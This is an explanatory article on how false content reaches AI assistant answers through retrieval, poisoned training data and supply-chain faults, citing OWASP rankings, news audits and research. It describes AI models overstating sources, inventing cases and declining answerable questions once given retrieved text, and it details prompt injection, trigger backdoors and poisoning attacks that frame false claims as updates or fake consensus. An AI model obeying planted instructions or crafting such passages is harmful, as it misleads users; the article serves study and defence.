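# How misinformation in AI outputs arises from retrieval errors, poisoned training data and supply-chain faults

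## The parts of an AI answering system and where falsehoods enter

Misinformation is false or misleading content presented as fact, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes produce it. They run on large language models (LLMs), which write text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. A model sometimes makes up a falsehood, but it can also pass on one from outside. A search step may have fetched a bad page, the training data may have contained false documents, or a third party may have supplied a faulty or altered model, component or data feed. Readers can seldom tell from an answer's wording which of these happened, because the model writes just as fluently when its source is wrong.

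An AI assistant is usually built from parts supplied by several organisations, though it looks like one program to the user. Suppose somebody asks it what a passport renewal costs in a country that raised the fee from 80 to 95 last spring.

### From the training data to the answer

The work on this answer began long before the question. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. The model predicts each token (a word or a fragment of a word) from the tokens before it, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so as to lower a quantity known as the loss:

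L = −Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

The training loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next in the text. The formula does not measure whether the text is true. If most pages in the training corpus, the collection of text used to train the model, give the passport fee as 80, the model lowers its loss by putting most of its probability on 80. The developer wrote almost none of the corpus. An invented fee in a forum post counts toward the loss in the same way as the fee on the passport office's own page, unless the developer filtered out the post or gave it less weight.

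The next stage is fine-tuning, in which the developer, or another company that has taken over the model, trains it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or suits a task such as answering customers. Contractors, users or other models may have written those examples, and fine-tuning trains the model to imitate any false answers among them. Some companies distribute fine-tuning as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a model somebody else made.

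Training then stops, and the weights stay as they are while the world moves on. Many assistants therefore look things up, a method with the name retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): software finds relevant text at the time of the question and gives it to the model to answer from. In a typical design the operator first cuts the documents of a search corpus into passages, pieces short enough to search and to place in the model's input. A second, smaller model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When the question arrives, the software computes its embedding q as well and scores every passage embedding p by the cosine of the angle between the two:

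score = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The system passes the k highest-scoring passages (the top-k) to the model. An assistant that searches the open web may send the question to a search engine instead, and the engine's ranking determines what the model receives.

A high score means a passage is about the right subject. "The renewal fee is 80" and "The renewal fee is 95" are about the same subject and have nearly the same embedding, so a page from before the increase can score as well as the current one. A plain top-k search also returns k passages even if all of them are poor. This matters most in a data void, a subject with few reliable pages, where the search returns whatever somebody has published.

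Next, ordinary software assembles the model's input, one long text containing the application developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the passages and any results from live data feeds. If the person wanted the fee in another currency, the software would add an exchange rate at this step. If that rate came from a feed that had stopped updating a week earlier, the converted fee would be wrong even though the original fee was correct.

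The software sends this text to a host, which may be the model's developer, a cloud company or the application's own servers. The host loads a copy of the model's weights. It then computes probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. Loading the wrong version of the weights, or a bug in the arithmetic, can alter the answer even if the model and the passages were sound.

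The system then shows the answer, with or without citations. A citation points the reader to a page, but the page may be wrong or may not support the sentence next to the link. An answer generated from the model's weights alone has no retrieved passage to cite. Working out which passages or training documents caused an output is a separate task, called attribution, and it usually produces estimates.

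### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the passages

The passport fee in an answer can thus come from the model's weights, which were trained on pages that state the fee, or from a passage that the model reads while answering. The difference matters most when someone has to correct an error.

If a web page lists the wrong passport fee, its owner can correct it or the operator can remove the page from the search corpus. Once the search index updates, later answers can use the right fee without any change to the model. If the error is in the model's weights, an engineer can't simply find the entry for passport fees and overwrite it, because there isn't one. The model learned about the fee from many documents, and that information is spread across numbers that also encode other information. Deleting the old pages from the web doesn't change a model that has already been trained. The developer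 has to retrain it, fine-tune it on corrections or edit the weights with a specialised method, and each host then has to load the new version. Copies that other companies downloaded earlier still contain the error.

An assistant can also have the wrong figure, 80, in its weights and the correct one, 95, in a retrieved passage. The passage may hide the error, but the error reappears when a search finds nothing useful.

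Retrieval is a standard remedy for false answers because documents are much easier to correct than a trained model. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of LLM risks. Its entry *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* puts retrieval first among the countermeasures and specifies "relevant and verified information from trusted external databases". The remedy depends on that verification. Another entry on the list covers weaknesses in embeddings and the stores that hold them. Such weaknesses can let attackers poison the retrieval results themselves, according to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP.

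### Accident, attack and invention

Falsehoods from outside enter an answer through retrieval, training data or the AI supply chain. The supply chain consists of the outside models, datasets, software, hosts and data feeds from which a company builds an AI product. A falsehood can enter through any of these routes by accident or because somebody put it there.

| Where the falsehood enters | By accident | By attack |
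|---|---|---|
| Search corpus | An outdated page, a satire that the search treats as news, a passage cut off from its qualification | A page or passage written so that the search will select it |
| Training corpus | Common errors, old facts, copies of copies | False documents placed where a developer's collection will pick them up |
| Models and adapters from third parties | A careless fine-tune that damages what the model knew | Weights altered to give a false answer on one subject |
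| Hosts and data feeds | A wrong model version, a stalled or mislabelled feed | A substituted model, a manipulated feed |

Poisoning is the deliberate placing of content in a search or training corpus to change a model's answers. Its effect on any one answer may be the same as that of an honest mistake. But unlike accidental errors, which occur wherever people happen to be wrong, poisoning targets a question the attacker has chosen, and the attacker studies what the system selects and writes content to match. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase, called the trigger, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal it.

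The pathways overlap. A dataset bought from a supplier is both training data and part of the supply chain. OWASP's categories overlap in the same way. SC Media lists training data among the things OWASP's supply chain entry covers, while data poisoning has a separate entry. Provenance, the record of where a document, dataset or model came from and what people did to it, lets an investigator tell where the trouble began.

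Unlike all of these, a hallucination is a false statement that the model produces without any source that says it. According to OWASP's 2025 entry, hallucinations occur when a model fills gaps in its training data with statistical patterns. The entry gives the example of ChatGPT inventing legal cases, which then caused trouble in court. Taking down a web page could not have prevented those citations, because no page contained them. The entry calls hallucination a major cause of misinformation, but also names biased training data and incomplete information as causes.

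Some errors are hard to classify. When a model misreads an accurate passage, no source contains the false statement, but the model would not have made it without the passage, so it makes sense to treat this as a retrieval error. OWASP describes another case, in which coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. Attackers note which names come up often and publish malicious packages under them, and developers who follow the assistant's advice install the attackers' code. The name was a hallucination when the model first produced it, but once the attacker has published the package, a later search can find a real page with that name.

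### Planted claims and planted instructions

An attacker who can get text in front of a model can write a false claim or a command. A page might claim that renewing a passport costs 120, payable at a certain website, and a model that accepts the page as evidence will repeat the claim. Or the page might contain a command to disregard all other sources and send the user to that website. This works if the model follows the command, even if it does not accept anything on the page as true. Security researchers call the second kind of attack prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the command comes from a document rather than the user.

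Prompt injection works because the software combines everything the model reads into one text. In an article on the OWASP list by the security company ReversingLabs, Jason Soroko of the firm Sectigo draws a comparison with databases. A program can use a parameterised query to send a user's text to a database separately from the command, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Soroko argues that language models have no equivalent and that every countermeasure "lowers probability without reaching zero".

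Instructions and false claims call for different defences. A filter can look for text that tells the model to do something, so attackers hide their instructions. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how invisible Unicode characters in shared documents caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to disclose a Slack two-factor authentication code without the text filters detecting anything. A filter can't recognise a false claim by its form, because "The fee is 120" is built just like "The fee is 95". Only comparison with a reliable source can show which is true.

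Injections and false claims can both persist. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that an injection written into a search corpus or an assistant's long-term memory affects every later session that reads from that store. A false claim stored there does the same. Deleting the text fixes either problem, since the model's weights have not changed.

### OWASP's ranking and its incident data

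OWASP's 2025 list defined misinformation as false or misleading information from an LLM that appears credible. OWASP revised the list in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the definition now covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or the action of an agent (a model that operates tools by itself). This is broader than falsehood, because an unsupported statement may be true. It also shifts attention from the reader to the system that produces the answer. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that hallucinates a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours on it.

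Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh in the new edition of OWASP's LLM Top 10. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes alone, but this time the project also tested their judgement against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). ReversingLabs, citing the project's co-chair Steve Wilson, describes a collection of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639, or about 86 per cent, had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter, because the project leads did not want "one noisy year of data" to overrule the practitioners (quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026).

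Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, which Invicti describes as the widest gap on the list. Prompt injection came first in the vote but fell outside the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP explains this as a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard against injection that few successful attacks reach a public database.

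Invicti read the gap over misinformation as a sign that practitioners underrate the danger. They may be right, but the count depends on what people report. A chatbot that misinforms a customer can end up in the newspapers or in court, while an injection that a company discovers internally may never become public. The figures also leave out the total number of answers the systems gave, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

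The data are even less helpful on the causes of misinformation. Accounts of the new edition report where each risk ranked but don't break down misinformation incidents by cause. The entries also mix causes with effects. DCOD describes OWASP's diagram of an attack as three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points, which are prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring holds amplifiers, including excessive agent permissions and embedding weaknesses. Misinformation is at the centre as one of the final harms, alongside data theft and runaway resource use. *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, explicitly treats injection and poisoning as separate risks and misinformation as the failure that results.

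An incident in which a poisoned model misled its users could therefore fit under poisoning, supply chain or misinformation. The best-known case in OWASP's 2025 entry is the Air Canada chatbot, which misinformed travellers and led to the airline losing a lawsuit. The entry lists the case under factual inaccuracies but does not specify whether the chatbot invented its answer or took it from a bad document. The ranks of the other entries do not show where false answers come from either, because many supply-chain incidents do not involve false answers. DCOD's example is postmark-mcp, an unofficial software package that secretly copied the emails of some 300 organisations to an outsider. The published figures suggest that misinformation is common among reported incidents, but they do not show how much of it comes from retrieval, training data, the supply chain or the model's own invention.

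## Wrong, outdated or misread passages in retrieval

Retrieval can put a false claim into an answer even without an attacker. The document store may be out of date, the software may cut or rank the documents badly, or the model may misread an accurate page. The passport office that raised its renewal fee from 80 to 95 can illustrate most of these faults.

### From the document store to the model's input

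If the operator last copied the passport office's website before a fee increase, the search corpus contains only the old fee, and no later step can supply the new one. The corpus may also contain both versions if someone added the new page without removing the old one. To have the search return the current page first, the operator has to record when each page took effect and rank or filter by that date.

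The software next cuts each document into passages, and a cut in the wrong place can separate a statement from the sentence that qualifies it. Suppose a page about passports reads "Renewal costs 95. Applicants under 16 pay 50." If the cut falls between the two sentences, a parent asking about a child's passport may get the answer 95, even though the page is correct and the passage reproduces it exactly. A cut can also separate a list from its heading, so that fees listed under "Prices until 31 March" look like current fees. Engineers often let neighbouring passages overlap by a few sentences, which can keep a statement together with a qualification that directly follows it, but not with one in a footnote at the end of the document.

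The encoder, the model that computes embeddings, then compresses each passage, whatever its length, into the same number of values. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of retrieval methods, describes this compression as a source of error. Details that distinguish one person or product from another can get lost. A question about diplomatic passports may retrieve the page on ordinary ones, and a question about one Maria Silva may retrieve a page about another. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) documents that off-the-shelf retrieval models have blind spots for individual entities, and that these are regular enough for a small additional model to predict. The paper also cites earlier evidence that dense embeddings produce more false matches as the collection grows, so a system that did well in a trial with a thousand documents may do worse with a million.

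The software then computes each passage's cosine score. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, the question is (4, 3), the page with the old fee is (3, 2) and the page with the new fee is (5, 3). The old page scores 18 / (5 × √13) = 0.998 and the new one 29 / (5 × √34) = 0.995. The old page ranks first, but the difference in scores has nothing to do with which fee is in force. The same can happen with real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The scores are meaningful only if the same version of the encoder produced the embeddings of both the question and the passage.

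The system keeps only the k highest-ranked passages. If k is 5, the passage ranked sixth has no effect on the answer. Copies make this worse, because five travel blogs that repeat the old fee in slightly different words can take all five places and push out the passport office's passage. Anyone who plants a false passage also has to get it into the top k for it to affect the answer.

Many systems therefore fetch a longer list, perhaps 100 passages, and rerank it with a cross-encoder, a slower model that processes the question and each passage together. It can detect that a passage concerns children or a different country. But it can only reorder what the first search found, and if it scores only relevance, it may rank a clear page listing an old fee above a brief notice of the new one.

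Finally, the answering model receives the passages, which may contradict each other. For example, three may give the wrong figure, 80, while one gives the correct figure, 95. The model can identify the correct figure from the passages only if the earlier steps kept a date or the publisher's name.

### How many sets of documents one embedding can select

Better training can reduce ranking errors, but an embedding of fixed size has room for only so many different results. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a bound. Take a corpus of n documents, and suppose that any group of k of them might be the right result for some question. The number of possible groups is C(n, k), or "n choose k"; 46 documents, for instance, form 1,035 pairs. Every embedding consists of d numbers and has length 1. For each group there must be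 a question embedding for which every document in the group outscores every document outside it by at least 2γ, a margin that protects the ranking against noise and rounding. Then

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof counts how many question embeddings fit into the space. Two questions that require different groups of documents must rank at least one pair of documents in opposite orders, each time by the full margin, so their embeddings are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question embeddings therefore don't overlap. They all lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most that many groups.

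With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, a million documents require at least 12 dimensions for all pairs, 425 for all groups of 100 and 3,296 for all groups of 1,000. Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The passport question needs only one passage and is far from the limit. Questions that need many documents at once, or that join unrelated conditions with "and" and "or", are closer to it.

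Weller and colleagues built a deliberately simple dataset called LIMIT to test real encoders. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that a fictional person likes, and each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a certain thing. Every question has two correct documents, and the questions cover almost all the pairs that 46 of the documents can form. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their first 100 results, while BM25, an older method that scores shared words, came close to perfect. BM25's advantage depended on the wording. When the researchers replaced the items with synonyms in a 46-document version, its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a reranker with all 46 documents in its input, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

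Later work casts doubt on embedding size as the cause of the low scores on LIMIT. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to select any k documents, so five are enough for LIMIT's pairs. With so few dimensions, however, the margin between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents can be tiny. For pairs from a million documents, a formula in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which is far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The paper also proves that the widest possible margin, about 1/(2√k), requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents. Because this grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size, an embedding of 768 numbers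 can search some 20 million passages well.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced retrieval failures to the encoders that turn questions into embeddings. They froze the document embeddings of 20 datasets and, for each question, used an optimiser that knew the right documents to look for a question embedding that would retrieve them. On almost every dataset, these optimised embeddings could reach a recall (the share of the right documents that a search returns) of 95% or more. Encoders that had to compute the embedding from the words of the question rarely passed 50% and often stayed below 25%. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions often share few words with the right documents, fine-tuning brought two encoders to an average recall of 0.957 and 0.982 on the training questions but only 0.148 and 0.245 on new ones. The document embeddings therefore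 allowed much better retrieval than the encoders achieved, though Wikum and colleagues note that a different way of training might do better.

Storing several embeddings per passage, one for each token, eases the problem but requires a larger index. On LIMIT, Wikum and colleagues measured a recall of 0.998 on new questions for a fine-tuned multi-vector model, against 0.068 for a much larger single-vector model. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that some retrieval tasks would need exponentially large single embeddings but can be handled by multi-vector embeddings of moderate size.

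### When the passages do not contain the answer

When a search fails, the model can decline to answer, answer from its weights or build an answer from passages that don't support one. These passages often look relevant. *SURE-RAG* (2026) distinguishes several near misses, including a passage that mentions the right entity but not the relation in question, and a set of passages that supplies only one step of a two-step answer.

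*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Contradictory passages are insufficient unless something in them resolves the contradiction. The definition does not require the answer to be true. An old page that gives the passport fee as 80 is sufficient context for a wrong answer, so a system that checks only for sufficiency will accept it.

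Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether questions from three benchmarks came with sufficient context to answer them. The model had earlier agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. In Musique, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer, 55.4% of questions lacked sufficient context. The researchers then recorded whether each tested model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined. Retrieval improved accuracy overall, but it also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while the rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of context may raise a model's confidence.

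The models still answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. Sometimes they knew the answer from pretraining, sometimes a passage supplied a missing fragment, and on yes/no questions they had an even chance of guessing right. A rule that forbids answering whenever the context is insufficient would block many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score fell below a threshold. Among the questions the system did answer, the share answered correctly rose by 2–10%.

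These models date from 2024, and results from 2026 show how much the instructions matter. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave models three-part questions on subjects such as British visa rules, with reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. When the prompt said only that this was the model's reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to say where it had no answer. The rates fell to 0% and 6%, though Llama now also withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. The test used only two small models and 30 cases, all written by one author, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

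Retrieval can also make a model decline to answer too often. In tests of *MuninAI* (2026), a retrieval framework for research groups, three models scored 0.176 to 0.306 lower with a fixed set of five retrieved documents than with none. With retrieval, the share of questions declined rose from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8. When the search had missed the right document, these models declined because the retrieved abstracts lacked the answer, even where they might have known it. Joren and colleagues saw the reverse, so retrieval has no uniform effect on how often models decline. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that many models gave plausible but ungrounded answers when the evidence was insufficient, while some, particularly smaller ones, declined when it was adequate.

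Instructing a model to stay within the passages doesn't help when a passage is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave small models five passages per question and, in one condition, replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one. As the title indicates, the instruction to decline to answer failed in that condition, although Mohammadi notes that it worked well in the same study when the evidence was missing. A model can detect that a page on passport photos doesn't mention the fee, but if the page gives an outdated fee, it looks the same as a current one.

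### An error budget

An operator who wants fewer false answers has to know whether to work on the search or on the model. The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 questions, the right passage reaches the model for 850, and the model answers 4% of those wrongly. For the other 150 it answers 40% wrongly, and in the remaining cases it declines or happens to know the answer. If r is the share of questions for which the right passage arrives, a the error rate with it and b the error rate without it, then

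errors = 1,000 × [r × a + (1 − r) × b]

which comes to 34 + 60 = 94.

| Change | Right passage arrives | Wrong with it | Wrong without it | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 4% | 40% | 34 + 60 = 94 |
| Better search | 950 | 4% | 40% | 38 + 20 = 58 |
| More careful reading | 850 | 2% | 40% | 17 + 60 = 77 |
| More declining | 850 | 4% | 10% | 34 + 15 = 49 |

Of the 94 errors, 60 (64%) are due to retrieval in the sense that the model never received the right passage. Perfect retrieval would prevent 54 of these, because the model would still misread 4% of the 150 passages it gained, and would leave 40 errors in total. Raising the number of correct retrievals from 850 to 950 would cut the total to 58, a larger reduction than the operator could get by halving the model's reading errors.

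Getting the model to decline more often looks even better in the table, but the table counts only wrong answers. Mohammadi's smaller model withheld 7% of covered parts. If this model also began to decline the 850 questions it could answer at that rate, users would lose about 60 answers, most of them correct. Whether fewer wrong answers justify that loss depends on the subject, but they probably do for questions about medicine doses.

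The budget also depends on how a team defines "the right passage". Suppose the model answers 80 because the retrieved page is outdated. If the team counts any passage about the fee as a successful retrieval, it will attribute the error to the model, even though the model read the page correctly.

### Accurate pages, inaccurate answers

A model may distort a passage even when retrieval returns the right one. Joren and colleagues found that models given enough context to answer a question usually answered wrongly more often than they declined to answer. Some of these errors occurred because the model failed to combine facts that were all in the context, for example in questions that required arithmetic.

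Models also distort sources more subtly, by overstating what they say. After Mohammadi told the models to stay within the material, most of the remaining errors were of this kind. "Most programmes require 6.5" became a required score of 6.5, and "many job sites prohibit bots" became a plain "no" when the question was whether bots were allowed. Each answer has a real source, which will probably seem to confirm the claim if the reader only glances at it. Such errors are also hard to count. Claude Haiku 4.5, as judge, found unsupported additions in 2% of the covered parts of its own answers and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging the same answers, found 17% and 19%. Mohammadi's own labels often differed from both judges' on these overstated claims.

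A model can also credit a correct fact to the wrong page, or a false statement to a publisher that never made it. This misattribution misinforms the reader about the source. It also keeps the reader from checking the claim and, when the statement is false, makes the publisher appear to have got something wrong.

### Audits of news and search assistants

Outside auditors see the question, the answer and the links, but not which passages reached the model. Their figures therefore can't be used to work out what share of errors comes from each source, and each audit counts something different as an error.

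The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published the broadest of these audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, with the BBC in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists assessed the answers for accuracy, sourcing and the separation of opinion from fact, and graded how serious each problem was. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers (EBU, 2025). Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. With minor issues included, 81% of the answers had some fault, according to the security association ASIS.

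The 45% can therefore include answers that got every fact right but lacked a proper source, so it doesn't measure how often answers were false. This distinction matters most for Gemini, which had significant issues in 76% of its answers. In the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing issues, compared with under 25% for every other assistant, so most of Gemini's poor result came from how it credited its sources. The 20% is a better guide to how often answers were false, though it includes both retrieval errors and invented claims.

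An earlier study by the BBC alone, from February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news. ASIS gives 37% for the later study, presumably for only the part that repeated the BBC's test, since the overall figure was 45%. The drop suggests that the assistants had improved, at least on BBC news.

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify an article from an excerpt, and published the results in the Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each to eight tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. An answer was graded "completely correct" only if all four items were right, and answers that were accurate but incomplete received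 a separate grade (Plagiarism Today, *AI Search Fails at Citation*, 2025). More than 60% of the answers were wrong, and the tools rarely expressed doubt (Nolan, *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, Fortune, 2025). The share of wrong answers ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, according to eWeek.

An error here means that a tool failed to identify an article from an excerpt. Few people use an assistant that way, and a tool that fails the test could still summarise the news correctly. But finding the document that contains a given sentence is about the simplest search task, and a tool that confidently names the wrong article when it fails will probably also attach wrong links to ordinary answers.

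The Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (CJR, January 2026) describes a test in which Wired asked several assistants about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro while the news was breaking. Some gave wildly inaccurate answers, and one replied, "That didn't happen." An assistant that can search may still answer from its weights, which were trained before the event.

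In 2026, the New York Times published a test it had commissioned of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary search results. The start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions with known answers, and repeated the test after Google changed the model. The Decoder reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October, with Gemini 2, and 91% in February, with Gemini 3. Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the answers. An answer counted as ungrounded if it linked to sites that "did not completely support the information", in the words of the Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald. The ungrounded share of correct answers rose from 37% to 56%.

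Together, these figures mean that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% to about 40%, even though accuracy rose. An ungrounded answer can still be correct, since the model may have drawn it from its weights or from a page it didn't link, but the reader can't confirm it by following the links. Oumi used the result to call half of the Overviews untrustworthy, a description that fits their links better than their factual accuracy.

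Google replied that the study had "serious holes". SimpleQA consists of questions with a single fixed answer, so the 91% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the system handles questions whose answer has changed, such as the passport fee. Yet The Decoder points out that at the scale of Google's search, even a 9% error rate would produce millions of wrong answers an hour.

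## Laboratory attacks that plant false passages, and the defences

Anyone who can add text to a search corpus can plant a false passage aimed at one particular question. Researchers have staged many such attacks on their own retrieval systems. Unlike outside auditors, they can see which passages reached the model, so they can tell whether an attack failed because the search did not retrieve the false passage or because the model did not use it.

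### The two conditions for a planted passage

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, described the attack on which most of this work builds. The attacker picks a target question Q and a false answer R, for example the question of what a passport renewal costs and the answer 120. The attacker can add passages to the corpus but can't see the rest of it or put questions to the answering model. A planted passage P then has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that P ranks among the k passages with the highest scores for Q:

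P ∈ Top-k(Q, D ∪ Γ)

D stands for the original corpus and Γ for all the planted passages. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when P is the only passage it reads:

LLM(Q, {P}) = R

A planted passage can rank high in the search results without producing the false answer. When Zou and colleagues planted copies of the question itself, the copies took all five places in the results on three benchmarks, but the false answer appeared in at most 6% of cases because the copies did not contain it. False statements sometimes rank well enough with nothing added to improve their rank. On one benchmark, such statements took 48% of the places and produced the false answer for 69% of the questions. On another, they took 99% of the places and produced it every time.

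PoisonedRAG passages combine text that resembles the question with text that supports the false answer. An attacker who has a copy of the encoder (the white-box setting) can tune the wording to raise the passage's retrieval score, but attackers without one (the black-box setting) did about as well.

Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, but the generation condition is closer to a rule of thumb, because in a working system the model usually reads P alongside other passages, which may contradict or support it.

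The original experiments date from early 2024, and Zou and colleagues presented them at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They attacked 100 questions from each of three question-answering benchmarks, all with a single factual answer, by planting five false passages per question in the benchmark's corpus. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 passages and HotpotQA 5,233,329, both from Wikipedia, while MS MARCO has 8,841,823 from the web. The system retrieved five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. It was just as high with a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

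These rates partly reflect the test setup, in which the attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five. On Natural Questions, 96% of the passages that reached the model were planted, so it rarely saw a competing one. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five passages, because clean passages filled the extra places. The success rate was also lower, at 52–72%, against an agent that wrote its own searches and could run several before answering.

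### Attacks with a single passage

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested the PoisonedRAG attack on a system that retrieved 50 passages per question. The attack never succeeded with one planted passage, but it succeeded on 66% of questions with five. An attacker who can plant only one passage therefore needs it to influence the answer more than the clean passages retrieved with it.

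Several newer attacks attempt this. CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), labels the correct answer as outdated. One version uses fixed wording, and in another a language model rewrites the text in more natural prose. AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025), supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller story in which the old answer was once right, certain events changed it, and several institutions now agree on the new one.

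Lu and colleagues compared the attacks on four small models of 4 to 8 billion weights, with one planted passage and five retrieved passages per question. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the four models.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
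| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

ToxicRAG's planted passages were the most successful, even though they ranked first less often than PoisonedRAG's. On Natural Questions, a planted passage came first in the search for 47% of questions in the ToxicRAG run, compared with 90% in the PoisonedRAG run. ToxicRAG's advantage must therefore come mostly from how the model uses the passage after retrieval.

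The exact percentages are less reliable. Lu and colleagues used only 115–127 clean passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA, and added 100 planted ones to each, so planted text made up nearly half of the first corpus and a third of the second. For MS MARCO they used 9,139 clean passages, and a planted passage reached the model on only 66% of questions. ToxicRAG succeeded on 61–63% of all MS MARCO questions, so the models seem to have accepted the false answer nearly every time they received it.

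The results also varied between runs. Llama 3 8B gave the false answer on 88%, 80% and 62% of questions in the main test, but on 71%, 70% and 56% in another test with apparently the same settings. The order of the three strongest attacks is therefore uncertain, though all three probably do outperform a single PoisonedRAG passage.

### Why updates and consensus persuade a model

Retrieval is meant to let newer text override what a model learned in training, so a model that works as intended will use a passage saying that the passport fee rose from 80 to 95 last spring. For the same reason, it can also use a passage that invents a rise from 95 to 120 in September.

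Presenting the false claim as an update also weakens the clean passages. If a planted passage gives the fee only as 120, the passport office's page, which lists 95, contradicts it. If the passage says that the fee was 95 until September and is now 120, the office's page seems to confirm the old fee and to be out of date on the new one.

Claims of consensus exploit a sensible rule in a similar way. Agreement among ten institutions is strong evidence if each investigated independently. If one author made up all ten endorsements, they are worth no more than that author's word, but the model receives ten names in either case. Checking whether the institutions acted independently, or endorsed anything, requires information from outside the passage.

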